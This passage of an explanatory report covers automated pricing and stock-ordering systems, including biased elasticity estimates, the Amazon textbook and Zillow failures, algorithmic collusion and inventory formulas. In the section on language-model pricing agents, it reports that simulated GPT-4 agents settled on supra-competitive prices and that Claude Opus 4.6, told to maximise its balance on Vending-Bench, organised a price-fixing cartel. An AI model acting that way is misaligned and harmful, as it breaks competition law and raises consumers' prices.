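| 3 (correct) | 9.00 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
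| 4 | 8.00 | 1,424 | 2,848 |
| 6 | 7.20 | 1,953 | 2,344 |

The mistaken estimate of 1.5 halves profit, while an estimate twice the true value reduces it by 22%. Underestimating elasticity is the more dangerous mistake because the formula's price rises without limit as the estimate falls toward 1. If the estimate is 1 or below, there is no best price, since every price increase would raise profit. Real demand does not behave like this at extreme prices, which is one reason to put a hard limit on what the software may charge.

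Sales at 18 euros do not reveal the error, because the 125 units the firm sells at that price fit a demand curve with an elasticity of 1.5 as well as one with an elasticity of 3. A system that fits its model to past sales and always charges the price that looks best may therefore stay at 18 euros indefinitely. A system that experiments will sometimes charge another price. At 16 euros, the firm would expect to sell 149 units but would actually sell 178, and it could use the difference to correct the model's estimate. Experimenting gives up some forecast profit now in return for better prices later.

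### Why past sales mislead

Past records usually contain more than one price, but the firm had reasons for each change. Suppose a shop sells 100 coats a week at 100 euros and cuts the price to 80 when winter ends. If the true elasticity is 3 and nothing else changed, sales would rise to 195. But the shop cut the price because demand had fallen by 28%, so it sells only about 140. A model fitted only to prices and sales treats the whole rise from 100 to 140 as the effect of the discount. It estimates an elasticity of about 1.5 instead of 3, the same error that halved profit above.

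Supermarkets can produce the opposite error. They may lower prices just before a holiday, when people would have bought more anyway, or move a discounted product to a better shelf. The model then attributes sales that had other causes to the discount and overestimates elasticity. Economists call both cases endogeneity, meaning that the price responds to something that also affects demand.

Zalando's past data sometimes seem to show that demand falls as discounts get deeper. To rule out this absurd result, Kunz and colleagues built their model so that its demand forecast never falls when the discount increases. The model could still estimate a price elasticity of 1.5 when the true value is 3.

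### The supermarket experiment

Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, measured this bias at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. Over 35 weeks from July 2019, the chain charged 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 test stores. The products included cheese, pasta, sweets and tissues. At first, each new price was the previous one multiplied by a random number between about 0.8 and 1.2, with some prices left unchanged. Another 34 stores, in a different market, kept the chain's usual pricing for comparison.

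Before the experiment, ordinary price changes gave an average elasticity of 2.05 in the test stores and 1.63 in the comparison stores. Once prices were random, elasticity dropped to 0.34 in the test stores and rose to 1.97 in the comparison stores. A 20% price cut raises sales by 56% if elasticity is 2, but by only 8% if it is 0.34.

Temporary promotions explain part of the gap. After Bray and colleagues adjusted for them, the estimated elasticity was about 1.1 with ordinary prices and 0.32 with random prices. The bias also varied between products. With the same adjustment, 63% of products had a higher estimated elasticity in the comparison stores than in the test stores during the experiment, up from 48% before it.

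The researchers also looked at prices that had stayed nearly constant for up to 12 weeks, in case shoppers might have needed more time to notice the new prices, and found that customers were still just as insensitive to price. An earlier supermarket experiment, in 1994, found an elasticity of 0.33 with experimental prices and 1.06 with ordinary ones. Both experiments covered only groceries, so they don't show how far off, or in which direction, estimates for coats or cruises would be.

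An elasticity of 0.34 is below 1, so under the formula the chain should have raised all these prices. Bray and colleagues say this could be a mistake because a low price on pasta may bring in people who also buy other things, and a high one may drive a customer away for good. The formula leaves out both effects, so it can produce a ruinous price even when the elasticity is correct.

The biased estimate looks more reasonable because an elasticity of 2 gives a price of twice the unit cost, which few people would question. Some researchers told the authors that they had discarded analyses showing elasticities below 1 because these would be harder to publish. A company that rejects odd-looking estimates could likewise keep the biased ones.

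### Random price tests

Random price tests remove the bias because the price no longer depends on demand. The main cost is the profit lost by charging prices that are probably wrong. In the example with a best price of 9 euros, testing prices 20% above and below it would reduce profit on the tested products by about 15%. Testing prices 5% above and below it would reduce profit by less than 1%.

Small price changes have a smaller effect on sales, which is harder to tell apart from ordinary variation. A change a quarter as large needs about 16 times as many observations to measure elasticity equally well. The extra observations roughly cancel the money saved by using a smaller change, although the loss on any one product stays small. Products that sell a few units a month may never provide enough data on their own.

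Deployers also have to decide what to randomise. Zalando randomises prices by product rather than by customer, so that shoppers see the same price for the same coat. But a shopper may then switch from a full-price boot to a similar discounted one, which makes demand for the full-price boot appear more sensitive to its own price than it is. Randomising close substitutes as a group, as Zalando did in its override experiments, reduces this error but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

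A firm can experiment with prices in some stores while pricing normally in others. In the second part of the supermarket study, the chain gave 50 of the 82 test stores prices that its pricing company expected to maximise profit, while the rest kept random prices. The chain assigned stores separately for each product category, and every week it moved three stores from optimised to random prices and three the other way. The stores with random prices could supply unbiased data while the others used prices based on what the company had learned. Bray and colleagues did not analyse the optimised prices, so the study does not show whether they earned more than the random ones.

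Some products are sold too briefly for a price test to finish. Rue La La, an online retailer of discounted designer clothes, makes most of its revenue from products it has never sold before. In *Analytics for an Online Retailer*, Ferreira, Lee and Simchi-Levi describe how it uses machine learning to predict demand for them. Because these products have no past sales, any such forecast has to rely on the sales records of similar products, and any bias in those records can affect it.

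### Instruments and causal models

A firm that cannot randomise its prices may look for an instrument, something that changes the price but affects sales only through the price. A rise in the wholesale cost of butter is a standard example, because shoppers do not see it. The firm then estimates elasticity using only the part of the price changes that the instrument explains.

This takes few resources if the data already exist, but good instruments are rare. In the supermarket study, wholesale prices had a reasonably strong link with shop prices for only 35 of the 409 products, and an index of producers' prices had one for 11. The price of the same product in the chain's more distant stores was a much stronger predictor, but using it did not close the gap with the experiment. This is probably because a chain lowers prices in all its stores at once before a holiday, so the distant price responds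 to the same demand.

Causal models are meant to remove the bias statistically. Schultz and colleagues adapted a method called double machine learning for Zalando. One model predicts a product's sales without using its future discount. A second predicts the discount from the same information, such as past sales and season. A third estimates elasticity by comparing the unexpected part of the discount with the unexpected part of the sales. If winter coats always get cheaper in January, the second model predicts that discount, and only departures from it are used to estimate elasticity.

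The researchers tested the method on Cyber Week, when Zalando's discounts are much deeper than usual. They removed earlier Cyber Weeks from the training data, so the models had to predict sales under an unfamiliar pricing policy. For 2022, the causal model's error was 61, compared with 80 for a conventional forecaster. The causal model also did better for 2020, but the two were about equal for 2019. When the earlier Cyber Weeks stayed in the training data, the conventional forecaster did better in all three years, with an error of 55 in 2022 compared with the causal model's 60.

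A causal model is therefore most useful when a firm is about to price differently from before, such as when an optimiser takes over pricing from people. However, the Cyber Week test only checked sales at the discounts Zalando offered and did not measure elasticity directly. In simulated data, where the true effect of price was known, the causal model's average error in estimating that effect was 25, compared with 46 for the usual forecaster.

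Training three models takes more work than training one, and the method can only correct for causes that appear in the data. If nobody records that discounted pasta also moved to a better shelf, the model will attribute the shelf's effect on sales to the price. The method also needs some price changes that it cannot predict, so it can learn almost nothing from the data of a firm that has always followed a fixed discount calendar.

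### When a simple rule is better

The optimal-price formula supports one of the oldest pricing rules, adding a fixed percentage to cost. With an elasticity of 3, the best price is 50% above cost, whatever the cost is. If the true elasticity is 2, a shop using this markup earns 11% less than it could, and if it is 4, 6% less. Both losses are much smaller than the 50% loss caused by trusting a bad estimate. A fixed markup is therefore sensible for a firm that knows roughly how sensitive its customers are to price but has too few sales, or too little random variation in prices, to measure it.

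Simple forecasting methods can also come close to more complex ones. In one comparison on Zalando's data, Kunz and colleagues found that assuming next week's sales would equal last week's gave an average error of 0.60, against 0.45 for the company's own model. The gap was much wider during an end-of-season sale, when the errors were 0.88 and 0.49. But repeating last week's figure only predicts sales if the price stays the same, so it cannot help a firm choose a new price.

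A more elaborate system also has to earn more than it costs. Zalando has billions of euros in sales, so its 6% gain is worth a great deal. For a shop that makes 200,000 euros of profit a year, the same gain would be 12,000 euros, less than the salary of someone to maintain the software.

A fixed markup works badly for seasonal stock because it doesn't depend on how many coats are left. In their simulation, Schultz and colleagues use a simple alternative that projects sales from the last four weeks, then cuts the price by 10% if the stock would outlast the season and raises it by 10% if the stock would run out early. A shop can follow this rule without knowing the elasticity. However, the rule lowers prices when demand is weak, so the resulting sales records would bias any model the shop later trained on them. Varying the price at random on a small share of products would give that model some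 reliable data.

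## How automated prices go wrong

Software can set a disastrous price without misjudging demand. Some pricing rules don't estimate demand and only react to what competitors charge. In other cases, managers adjust the software's prices in bulk, or the price suits the seller and harms the buyer. Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. A price of one penny brings a rush of orders within minutes, but prices that competing programs have pushed up together look like success in every firm's accounts.

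### Two rules and a 23-million-dollar textbook

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest new copy on Amazon of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, cost $1,730,045.91. Used copies started at $35.54, according to Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011), which quotes his account.

Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each used automatic pricing to sell a new copy of the book. Eisen, quoted in The Register (2011), explained that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and was charging enough extra to buy profnath's if an order came in.

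Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 in every round, a rise of about 27%. If bordeebook had started at 35 dollars, the number of rounds n needed to reach the highest recorded price would follow from

35 × 1.2684^n = 23,698,655.93

which gives n = 56.5, or about eight weeks at one round a day.

| Rounds completed | Bordeebook's price in dollars |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
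| 10 | 377 |
| 20 | 4,068 |
| 30 | 43,858 |
| 40 | 473,000 |
| 50 | 5.1 million |
| 56 | 21.2 million |
| 57 | 26.9 million |

The $35 starting price is an assumption based on the price of used copies, since Eisen saw the new copies only after their prices had passed $1 million. The last part of the climb can be calculated without that assumption. When he found the book, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times $1,730,045.91, or about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds bring it to $23.7 million, almost exactly the peak price.

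The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price peaked on 18 April, when profnath noticed it. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts that profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's fell automatically to $134.97. But bordeebook's rule was still running, so prices would have climbed again if profnath had gone back to its old rule.

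Any two rules of this kind raise prices without limit if the product of their multipliers is more than 1, and lower them towards zero if it is less than 1. If two sellers each charged 0.9983 times the other's price, their prices would halve about every 204 rounds.

Sales figures would not have revealed the problem, because an obscure textbook may sell no copies in eight weeks even at a normal price. A rule that blocks any single rise above 30% would also have missed it, because no step exceeded that limit. A maximum price of 200 dollars would have stopped the climb in the eighth round. A seller could also compare each price with the one a month earlier, or with the price of used copies.

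### The one-penny fault

In December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site to one penny for about an hour on a Friday evening. Many independent sellers used the program to adjust their prices. *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* (2014), a report in the Guardian, described small firms that feared heavy losses. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but its warehouses had already sent some out.

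The sellers could notice this failure quickly because orders poured in, but they lost money on each one. The textbook's price did little harm for weeks because nobody was likely to pay it, whereas stock priced at a penny can sell out before anyone reads an email. Sellers therefore need a minimum price that blocks anything lower before it reaches the shop, and an alarm for a sudden jump in orders as a second defence. If the minimum is stored only in the repricing program, a fault in that program may disable it too.

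### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, used software to decide how much to pay for houses. Its Zillow Offers business, which opened in 2018, made cash offers to homeowners, did light repairs and resold the houses.

At first, local estate agents estimated a price, staff compared it with the algorithm's, and a team in Seattle vetted the result, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Zillow later scaled these checks back to make offers faster and more cheaply. In February 2021 it began using the Zestimate, its automated valuation, as its initial offer in some markets. This took the pricing expert out of that step, according to the investors' complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022).

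Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Zestimate's median error was 2% for houses listed for sale and 6.9% for others. Owners who ask for a cash offer have often not listed the house, so the larger figure is probably a better guide to the error on their houses. Zillow aimed to end up between a 2% loss and a 2% gain on each house, which left little room for an error of that size.

A firm that buys houses tends to overpay even if its valuations are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose the firm makes offers on 100 houses, each worth 300,000 dollars. Half the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, the firm buys 30 houses at 315,000 dollars and 10 at 285,000. It overpays by an average of 7,500 dollars per house, or 2.5%.

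In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast. The company's offers were too low, so it bought fewer houses than it wanted but made an unusually large profit on them. In the second quarter the gain was 5.76% per house, nearly three times the top of its target range. Jeremy Wacksman, then chief operating officer, told an investment conference that a good part of this came from rising house prices. Although profitable, a result so far outside the range was evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

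Zillow then raised its offers. Redfin, a competitor, had already become more cautious in March. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032.

Zillow learned the results of these purchases slowly. Houses that it sold in March had taken a median of about 50 days to resell, and those it sold in October had taken 84. At the third quarter's average pace, Zillow would have bought more than 8,800 other houses in 84 days. A firm in this position needs signs of trouble before its final sales. Zillow could have watched the growing gap between purchases and sales, the longer resale times, and how many houses it was listing for less than it had paid. When analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets checked a sample of its listings that autumn, two-thirds were priced below what Zillow had paid, with an average discount of 4.5%.

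Zillow stopped making new offers in mid-October and blamed shortages of labour and supplies. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about 304 million dollars and expected to lose another 240 to 265 million the next quarter, or up to 569 million in all. Most of the second amount related to houses it was already under contract to buy, so stopping the software did not prevent those losses.

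### Two explanations for the losses

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the company's forecasts, telling investors that it had been unable to predict house prices accurately enough to make this "a safe business to be in", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). He said the error rate had been far more volatile than the company had thought possible.

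Investors who sued Zillow blamed its managers, alleging that a programme called Project Ketchup, meant to help the company catch up with its competitors, added "overlays" to the prices set by the algorithm and pricing analysts. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes the alleged increases as up to 7%. The court's 2022 order, based on the same complaint, gives an average increase of 4% to 8% across all markets between about June and August 2021. The two descriptions do not quite match, since the average could not reach 8% if no increase exceeded 7%.

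The investors also allege that Zillow tried to recover the extra cost by ordering smaller repairs and paying contractors less. Contractors then refused jobs, and unsold houses piled up. By this account, Zillow partly caused the labour shortage that it blamed in October.

These allegations are unproven, and Zillow denies fraud. Bloomberg Businessweek's interviews support part of the investors' account. The current and former employees, competitors and business partners it interviewed attributed the failure to how the company used its software, rather than to bad data or faulty code. One unnamed source said Zillow had raised its offers in the second quarter.

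Both explanations could be true. The models may have forecast too low in spring, which led managers to add a fixed percentage, and then growth in house prices may have slowed while the percentage stayed in place. The 4.5% average discount is about the size of the alleged overlays, but a slower market could have produced it too. To separate the two causes, Zillow would have to compare each resale price with the algorithm's figure before anyone raised it, and it has not published that comparison.

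If the investors are right, Zillow removed the people who looked at individual houses while other people changed the prices of thousands at once. An error in such an overlay affects every house in the market, whereas a pricing expert who misjudges a kitchen overpays for only one. A deployer that controls case-by-case overrides should therefore also record and test any adjustment that managers make to all prices together.

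The suit will probably end without a ruling on who is right. In 2022 the court let most of the suit proceed, but at that stage it had to treat the allegations as true. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal against the investors' right to sue as a group. According to Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, Zillow agreed on 28 October to pay 212.5 million dollars without admitting wrongdoing. A judge still has to approve the settlement. Insurance should cover about 48 million dollars of it.

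### High prices without an agreement

Competing programs can also settle on high prices even when nobody has told them to cooperate and they cannot communicate. Economists call this tacit collusion when each seller keeps its price high because it expects rivals to respond to a cut.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed how it can arise in a simulation, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two programs sold similar products and chose among 15 prices in each round. They used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. Each program kept a table with an entry for every price it could charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous round, or 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimated the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updated one entry:

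New value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (profit this round + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

Here, *a* is the weight given to the latest result, and the 0.95 makes future profit count slightly less than present profit. The program usually charged the price with the highest value but sometimes picked one at random, and did so less often as the simulation went on. It had no information about demand or how its competitor made decisions.

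In the main version of the market, each unit cost 1 to supply. Two sellers that each chose their best price, taking the other's as given, would both charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The programs charged prices in between, and their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The threat of retaliation gives sellers an incentive to keep prices high. If the competitive profit is set at 100 per round, two sellers that both charge the monopoly price of 1.92 earn 151 each. A seller that undercuts to about 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns 185 for that round, a gain of 34. But if the other responds with the competitive price for just one round, and the first matches it, the seller that undercut earns 100 instead of 151, so it loses more than it gained.

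The programs learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in the next, and over several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier level. This temporary price war is better evidence of punishment than high prices alone, which could have meant that the programs had simply failed to learn how to compete.

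More competitors weakened the effect without removing it. The programs achieved about 85% of the possible increase in profit with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The main objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, in a market where demand hardly changed. At one round an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that a firm could train its program in a simulated market before using it. But real competitors may behave differently from the simulated ones.

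The result also depends on how the program learns. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) let programs update their estimates for prices they had not charged by calculating what those prices would have earned. Prices then came much closer to the competitive level. A program is less likely to get stuck at a high price if it can calculate that a lower one would have won more customers.

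### Evidence from German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect in a live market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record lists the stations that adopted it. The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden shifts in a station's behaviour, such as more price changes a day, smaller price changes and faster reactions to nearby competitors.

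Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand as an instrument for a station's own adoption.

Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software did not simply estimate demand better. In an earlier, 2020 version of the study, the researchers found that margins in places with two stations did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

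Because the researchers never saw the software, they could not check whether it punished price cuts. They may also have misidentified some of the stations that adopted it. And fast software can raise prices even if it has not learned to punish cuts. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that if one seller can respond to every price change at once, its slower competitor gains little from cutting its price and may not do so. That explanation fits less well with the finding that margins rose only when both stations adopted the software.

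A firm in this position would see nothing wrong in its figures. Its margins are up and its forecasts may be accurate, because the software has learned how competitors respond. To find the pattern, someone has to look for it. One way is to repeat the simulation's test by briefly cutting the price in a few places and checking whether the firm's software and its competitors' software start a short price war, then return to the old price. Another is to compare margins in places with and without competitors.

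### Pricing agents built on language models

Language models could remove the need for long training on pricing, since the text they were trained on already includes a lot about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025. They put pairs of agents based on GPT-4 in a simulated market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each round, an agent received its past prices and profits, its competitor's past prices, and the notes it had written for itself, then set a new price.

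The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds without being told to collude. The wording of their instructions had a large effect. Both versions told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but agents that were also reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales set lower prices. The researchers traced part of the difference to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

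This makes the instructions part of the deployer's pricing system. An employee who rewrites a sentence for clarity could raise prices across the whole range, and nobody reading the sentence would expect it.

Agents that can send messages may collude openly. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with language models as sellers and found that they colluded more when they could talk to each other. The extent of collusion also depended on the model and on pressure from a simulated authority. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, proposed common prices to its competitors and recruited them into a cartel.

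All three are simulations, and collusion is easier in them than in most real markets because there are few sellers, they often use the same model, and demand is simple. An agent may also treat the task as a game. Large retailers mostly set prices with forecasts and optimisers like Zalando's, which do not plan a response to a particular competitor. A shop that lets a language model set its prices, with a single instruction to maximise profit, is much closer to the experiments. Such a shop can test its own instructions in the same kind of simulation before the agent sets a real price, and it can block the agent from contacting competitors.

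### Different prices for different buyers

A seller can also charge two people different prices for the same product at the same moment. In personalised pricing, the seller uses information about each buyer to estimate how much that person will pay, and sets the price accordingly. A price test may look identical to a shopper, but it assigns prices at random.

*Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), by Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, tested prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. The investigators had 437 volunteers in four cities add the same products from the same shops to their baskets at the same time and record the prices. The volunteers shopped simultaneously so that ordinary price changes during the day could not explain the differences between their prices.

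About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some had five. The largest gap between the highest and lowest price for a product was 23%. Total prices for the same basket varied by about 7%, which the investigators estimated could cost a household around 1,200 dollars a year. That estimate assumes that the household keeps getting the higher prices. High and low prices will largely balance out over a year if chance assigns each one separately, but not if the software keeps a household in the same expensive group for months.

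Instacart replied that retailers set the prices and that only a small number of them ran tests. It said the tests were short and random and used no personal or demographic data. The study showed that prices differed but did not establish why, so it does not contradict Instacart's account. Later in December 2025, Instacart ended the tests.

Testing different prices on different shoppers gives a cleaner comparison than Zalando's tests across products, because both groups want the same product in the same week. But shoppers who compare screens can find out that they paid more than someone else, and they cannot tell a random test from a personalised price.

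Instacart, or an auditor with access to its records, could tell the two apart. In a random test, new and regular customers, or people in rich and poor districts, should pay the same on average, apart from small chance differences. A lasting gap between such groups would mean the assignment was not random, or that something related to income or loyalty had influenced it. This could happen even if the software did not use income, since a postcode or type of phone can act as a substitute.

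It is unclear how many retailers personalise prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (2025) reported in initial findings from its study of "surveillance pricing" that pricing consultants and software suppliers could use details such as location and browsing history to target prices at individuals. It illustrated many of these uses with hypothetical examples, so the findings are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often retailers use them to personalise prices.

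Personalised prices help some buyers and harm others. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran randomised price tests at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. They estimated that the most profitable single price would raise profit by 55% over the existing price, and that personalised prices would add another 19%. More than 60% of customers would pay less under personalised prices than under the most profitable single price, but customers as a group would be worse off, because those who paid more would lose more than the others would gain. Most of the extra profit would come from correcting the single price, which a firm can do without charging customers different prices.

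## Ordering stock automatically

An ordering system starts from a demand forecast, as a pricing system does. It also needs data on how long the supplier takes to deliver and whether ordering too much costs more than ordering too little. For example, a shop loses sales if it runs out of milk, but has to throw milk away if it orders more than it can sell.

### From forecast to order

Some systems track stock continuously and place an order when it falls to a set quantity, the reorder point. The lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. If a product sells one unit a day and has a lead time of seven days, a reorder point of 10 covers the seven units customers will probably buy during the wait and leaves three in reserve.

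Other systems look at stock on fixed days, such as every Monday, and order enough to bring it back to an order-up-to level, also called the base stock:

Order = order-up-to level − stock in hand − stock already on order

If the target level is 117 units, and the shop has 35 with another 20 on their way, the system orders 62. If it doesn't count the 20 on their way, it orders 82 and buys those 20 units twice.

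The best level is easiest to work out for a product that sells in a single period and is then worthless, such as a newspaper. Suppose a lost sale costs the shop 4 euros and an unsold unit costs 1 euro. One more unit on the shelf saves 4 euros if somebody wants it and wastes 1 euro if nobody does, so it is worth adding as long as the chance that somebody wants it is above one in five. The shop should therefore stock enough to meet all demand in 80% of periods:

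4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80

If demand is normally distributed with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, its 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the average, or about 117 units (100 + 0.84 × 20).

| Units stocked | Chance of running out | Average lost sales | Average unsold units | Average cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84% | 21.7 | 1.7 | 88.3 |
| 100 | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 39.9 |
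| 117 | 20% | 2.2 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| 140 | 2% | 0.2 | 40.2 | 40.9 |

A shop that stocks the average demand of 100 pays 43% more than it needs to, even though its forecast is correct. The system has to predict both the average demand and how much demand varies.

Most goods keep for longer than a day, and suppliers are sometimes late. Qi, Shi and colleagues, in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, give a standard formula for that case:

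Level = d × (R + L) + z × √((R + L) × s² + d² × u²)

Here d is average daily demand and s its standard deviation, R is the number of days between reviews, and L is the average lead time and u its standard deviation. The value of z depends on the costs, and is 0.84 for the 80th percentile. For example, a shop might sell an average of 10 units of a product a day, with a standard deviation of 4. If it reviews stock weekly and deliveries take three days on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 days, the level is again about 117. With a punctual supplier it would be 111, so more than a third of the 17 units in reserve cover late deliveries.

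The percentile rises when unsold goods keep their value. A shop that makes 4 euros on each sale and loses 6 cents by holding a 6-euro item for another week should stock enough to meet demand 98.5% of the time, since 4 / 4.06 is 0.985. That calculation is dangerous for goods that go out of date, because it assumes unsold stock will be worth as much next week. Someone at the deployer has to set these costs, and the software will apply them to every product even if they are wrong.

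### Learning the order directly

Stock-ordering systems usually forecast demand and lead time, then use a formula to turn the forecasts into an order. An end-to-end system learns to produce the order directly from past sales, delivery times and product details. Qi and colleagues built one for the Chinese online retailer JD.com because they suspected that errors in the two forecasts compound when a formula combines them.

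The network's training examples are past orders, recalculated to what each should have been given the demand and delivery dates that followed. Suppose the next delivery comes seven days after this one, and being short of a unit costs four times as much per day as storing it. The best order covers the first six days, because a unit for the seventh day would cost six days of storage, while making the customer wait one day for the next delivery costs only as much as four. The network learns to come as close as it can to these ideal orders using only what was known when each order was placed. It also outputs its forecasts of demand and lead time, which staff can check when an order seems odd.

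On past data for 24,333 food products, the end-to-end system's costs were 23% higher than they would have been with perfect foresight. The gap was 36% for the better of a pair of two-step methods built from the same kind of network, and 46% for the better of two textbook formulas.

The field test ran in 12 distribution centres from 30 March to 30 April 2020, and compared the new system with JD.com's existing software for tea sets and cooking ingredients. Total cost was 40% lower with the new system, and products were out of stock on 17% of days instead of 26%. However, the marketing and retail teams had volunteered the products that used the new system. The researchers matched these to other products with similar demand and lead times, but matching cannot correct for differences such as more attentive staff. The volunteered products were already about 6% cheaper to manage in the month before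 the test. Allowing for that and for the change in the comparison group, the saving is about 37%.

It is unclear how much of this saving came from the software alone. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that JD.com's sales managers could accept, change or ignore the software's recommendations. In May 2020, just after the field test, managers accepted only 14% of the orders, by value, without changing them. Two months later the share was about 71%. Hu and colleagues take the increase as a sign that managers were convinced of the system's accuracy, but it could equally mean that they had stopped checking closely.

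JD.com has since found that the original system performs poorly when demand fluctuates, according to *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025). A one-month test on tea sets and flour would have been unlikely to expose this weakness.

Amazon, which had already made it harder for staff to override orders, tried reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), by Dhruv Madeka and colleagues, describes training the software on a simulation that replayed two years of demand for 80,000 products, then testing it on 19 later weeks. The best version earned 79% of what perfect foresight would have earned, against 65% for an order-up-to rule. But a simple adjustment that made the rule order less when lead times were long raised its result to 74%, so most of the apparent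 advantage of machine learning came from comparing it with a rule that over-ordered.

Simulated gains may not carry over to real warehouses, where suppliers deliver late or in parts. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three live tests of learned ordering systems against an order-up-to rule at a large online retailer, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. Stock fell by 15.2% in the first test but rose by 11.1% and 3.3% in the other two, which used a system trained on a more realistic model of deliveries. Extra stock costs money to hold but prevents lost sales, so a change in stock alone doesn't show whether a system did better. A company that adopts machine learning to reduce its stock may end up holding more.

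Foster, Jia and Madeka (2023), in *Contextual Bandits for Evaluating and Improving Inventory Control Policies*, suggest a check that works for any ordering system. An analyst tests whether changing a small fraction of the system's past orders would have earned much more. If so, the system has room to improve.

*DeepStock* (2026) describes the largest known deployment, a reinforcement-learning system that, as of October 2025, managed the ordering of every product Alibaba sold on its consumer platform. This does not necessarily mean that every order takes effect without approval. Alibaba's researchers found that standard reinforcement learning produced orders that were hard to interpret, so they built the older order-up-to formula into what the network learns.

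This also reduced the work of developing the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that one learning method had to be tried with 32 settings before it beat a strong competitor, but with only seven once it had the order-up-to structure. According to the survey, Alibaba valued cutting the share of products out of stock by one percentage point about as much as selling the stock two days sooner. Alibaba estimates that the system freed hundreds of millions of renminbi in capital, but that estimate compares one summer with the previous one, and other things may also have changed between them.

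### Stock that exists only in the computer

All of these methods subtract the stock in hand, but the computer's figure for it is often wrong. Errors arise when a thief takes a jar, a cashier scans one flavour four times instead of scanning each of four flavours, or someone puts a box on the wrong shelf.

If a product has a reorder point of 10 and the computer shows 12 units when the shelf is empty, the system doesn't order more. Customers can't buy the product, so the recorded stock stays at 12. The system records zero sales each day, and the forecast drifts down towards zero. The reorder point is based on the forecast, so it falls too, which makes an order even less likely. The product can stay off sale until somebody counts the shelf.

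If the computer showed two units when the shelf held three, the shop would only order slightly too early. Overstating stock is more harmful because it stops the sales that would have revealed the error.

Stock records are often wrong. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, compared nearly 370,000 records from 37 shops of one American retailer with physical counts and found that 65% were inaccurate. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy in Retailing* (2019), a study for the trade group ECR, Rekik, Syntetos and Glock found errors in about 60% of records and estimated that correcting them raised sales by 4% to 8%. Both rates include records that were wrong by a single unit, so the share of products stuck in the way described above is much lower. The rise in sales is a better measure of the damage, and it is large for a business that makes only a few cents of profit on each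 euro of sales.

The system can flag likely errors itself. If a product sells one unit a day on average and customers arrive independently, the chance of selling none for seven days is about 1 in 1,100, so a week without sales is a good reason to send someone to check the shelf. For a product that sells once a month, equally strong evidence would take seven months without a sale, so only regular counting will find the error in time.

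The flag has to use the forecast from before sales stopped, because a system that keeps updating its forecast will soon predict zero sales.

### Sales that never happened

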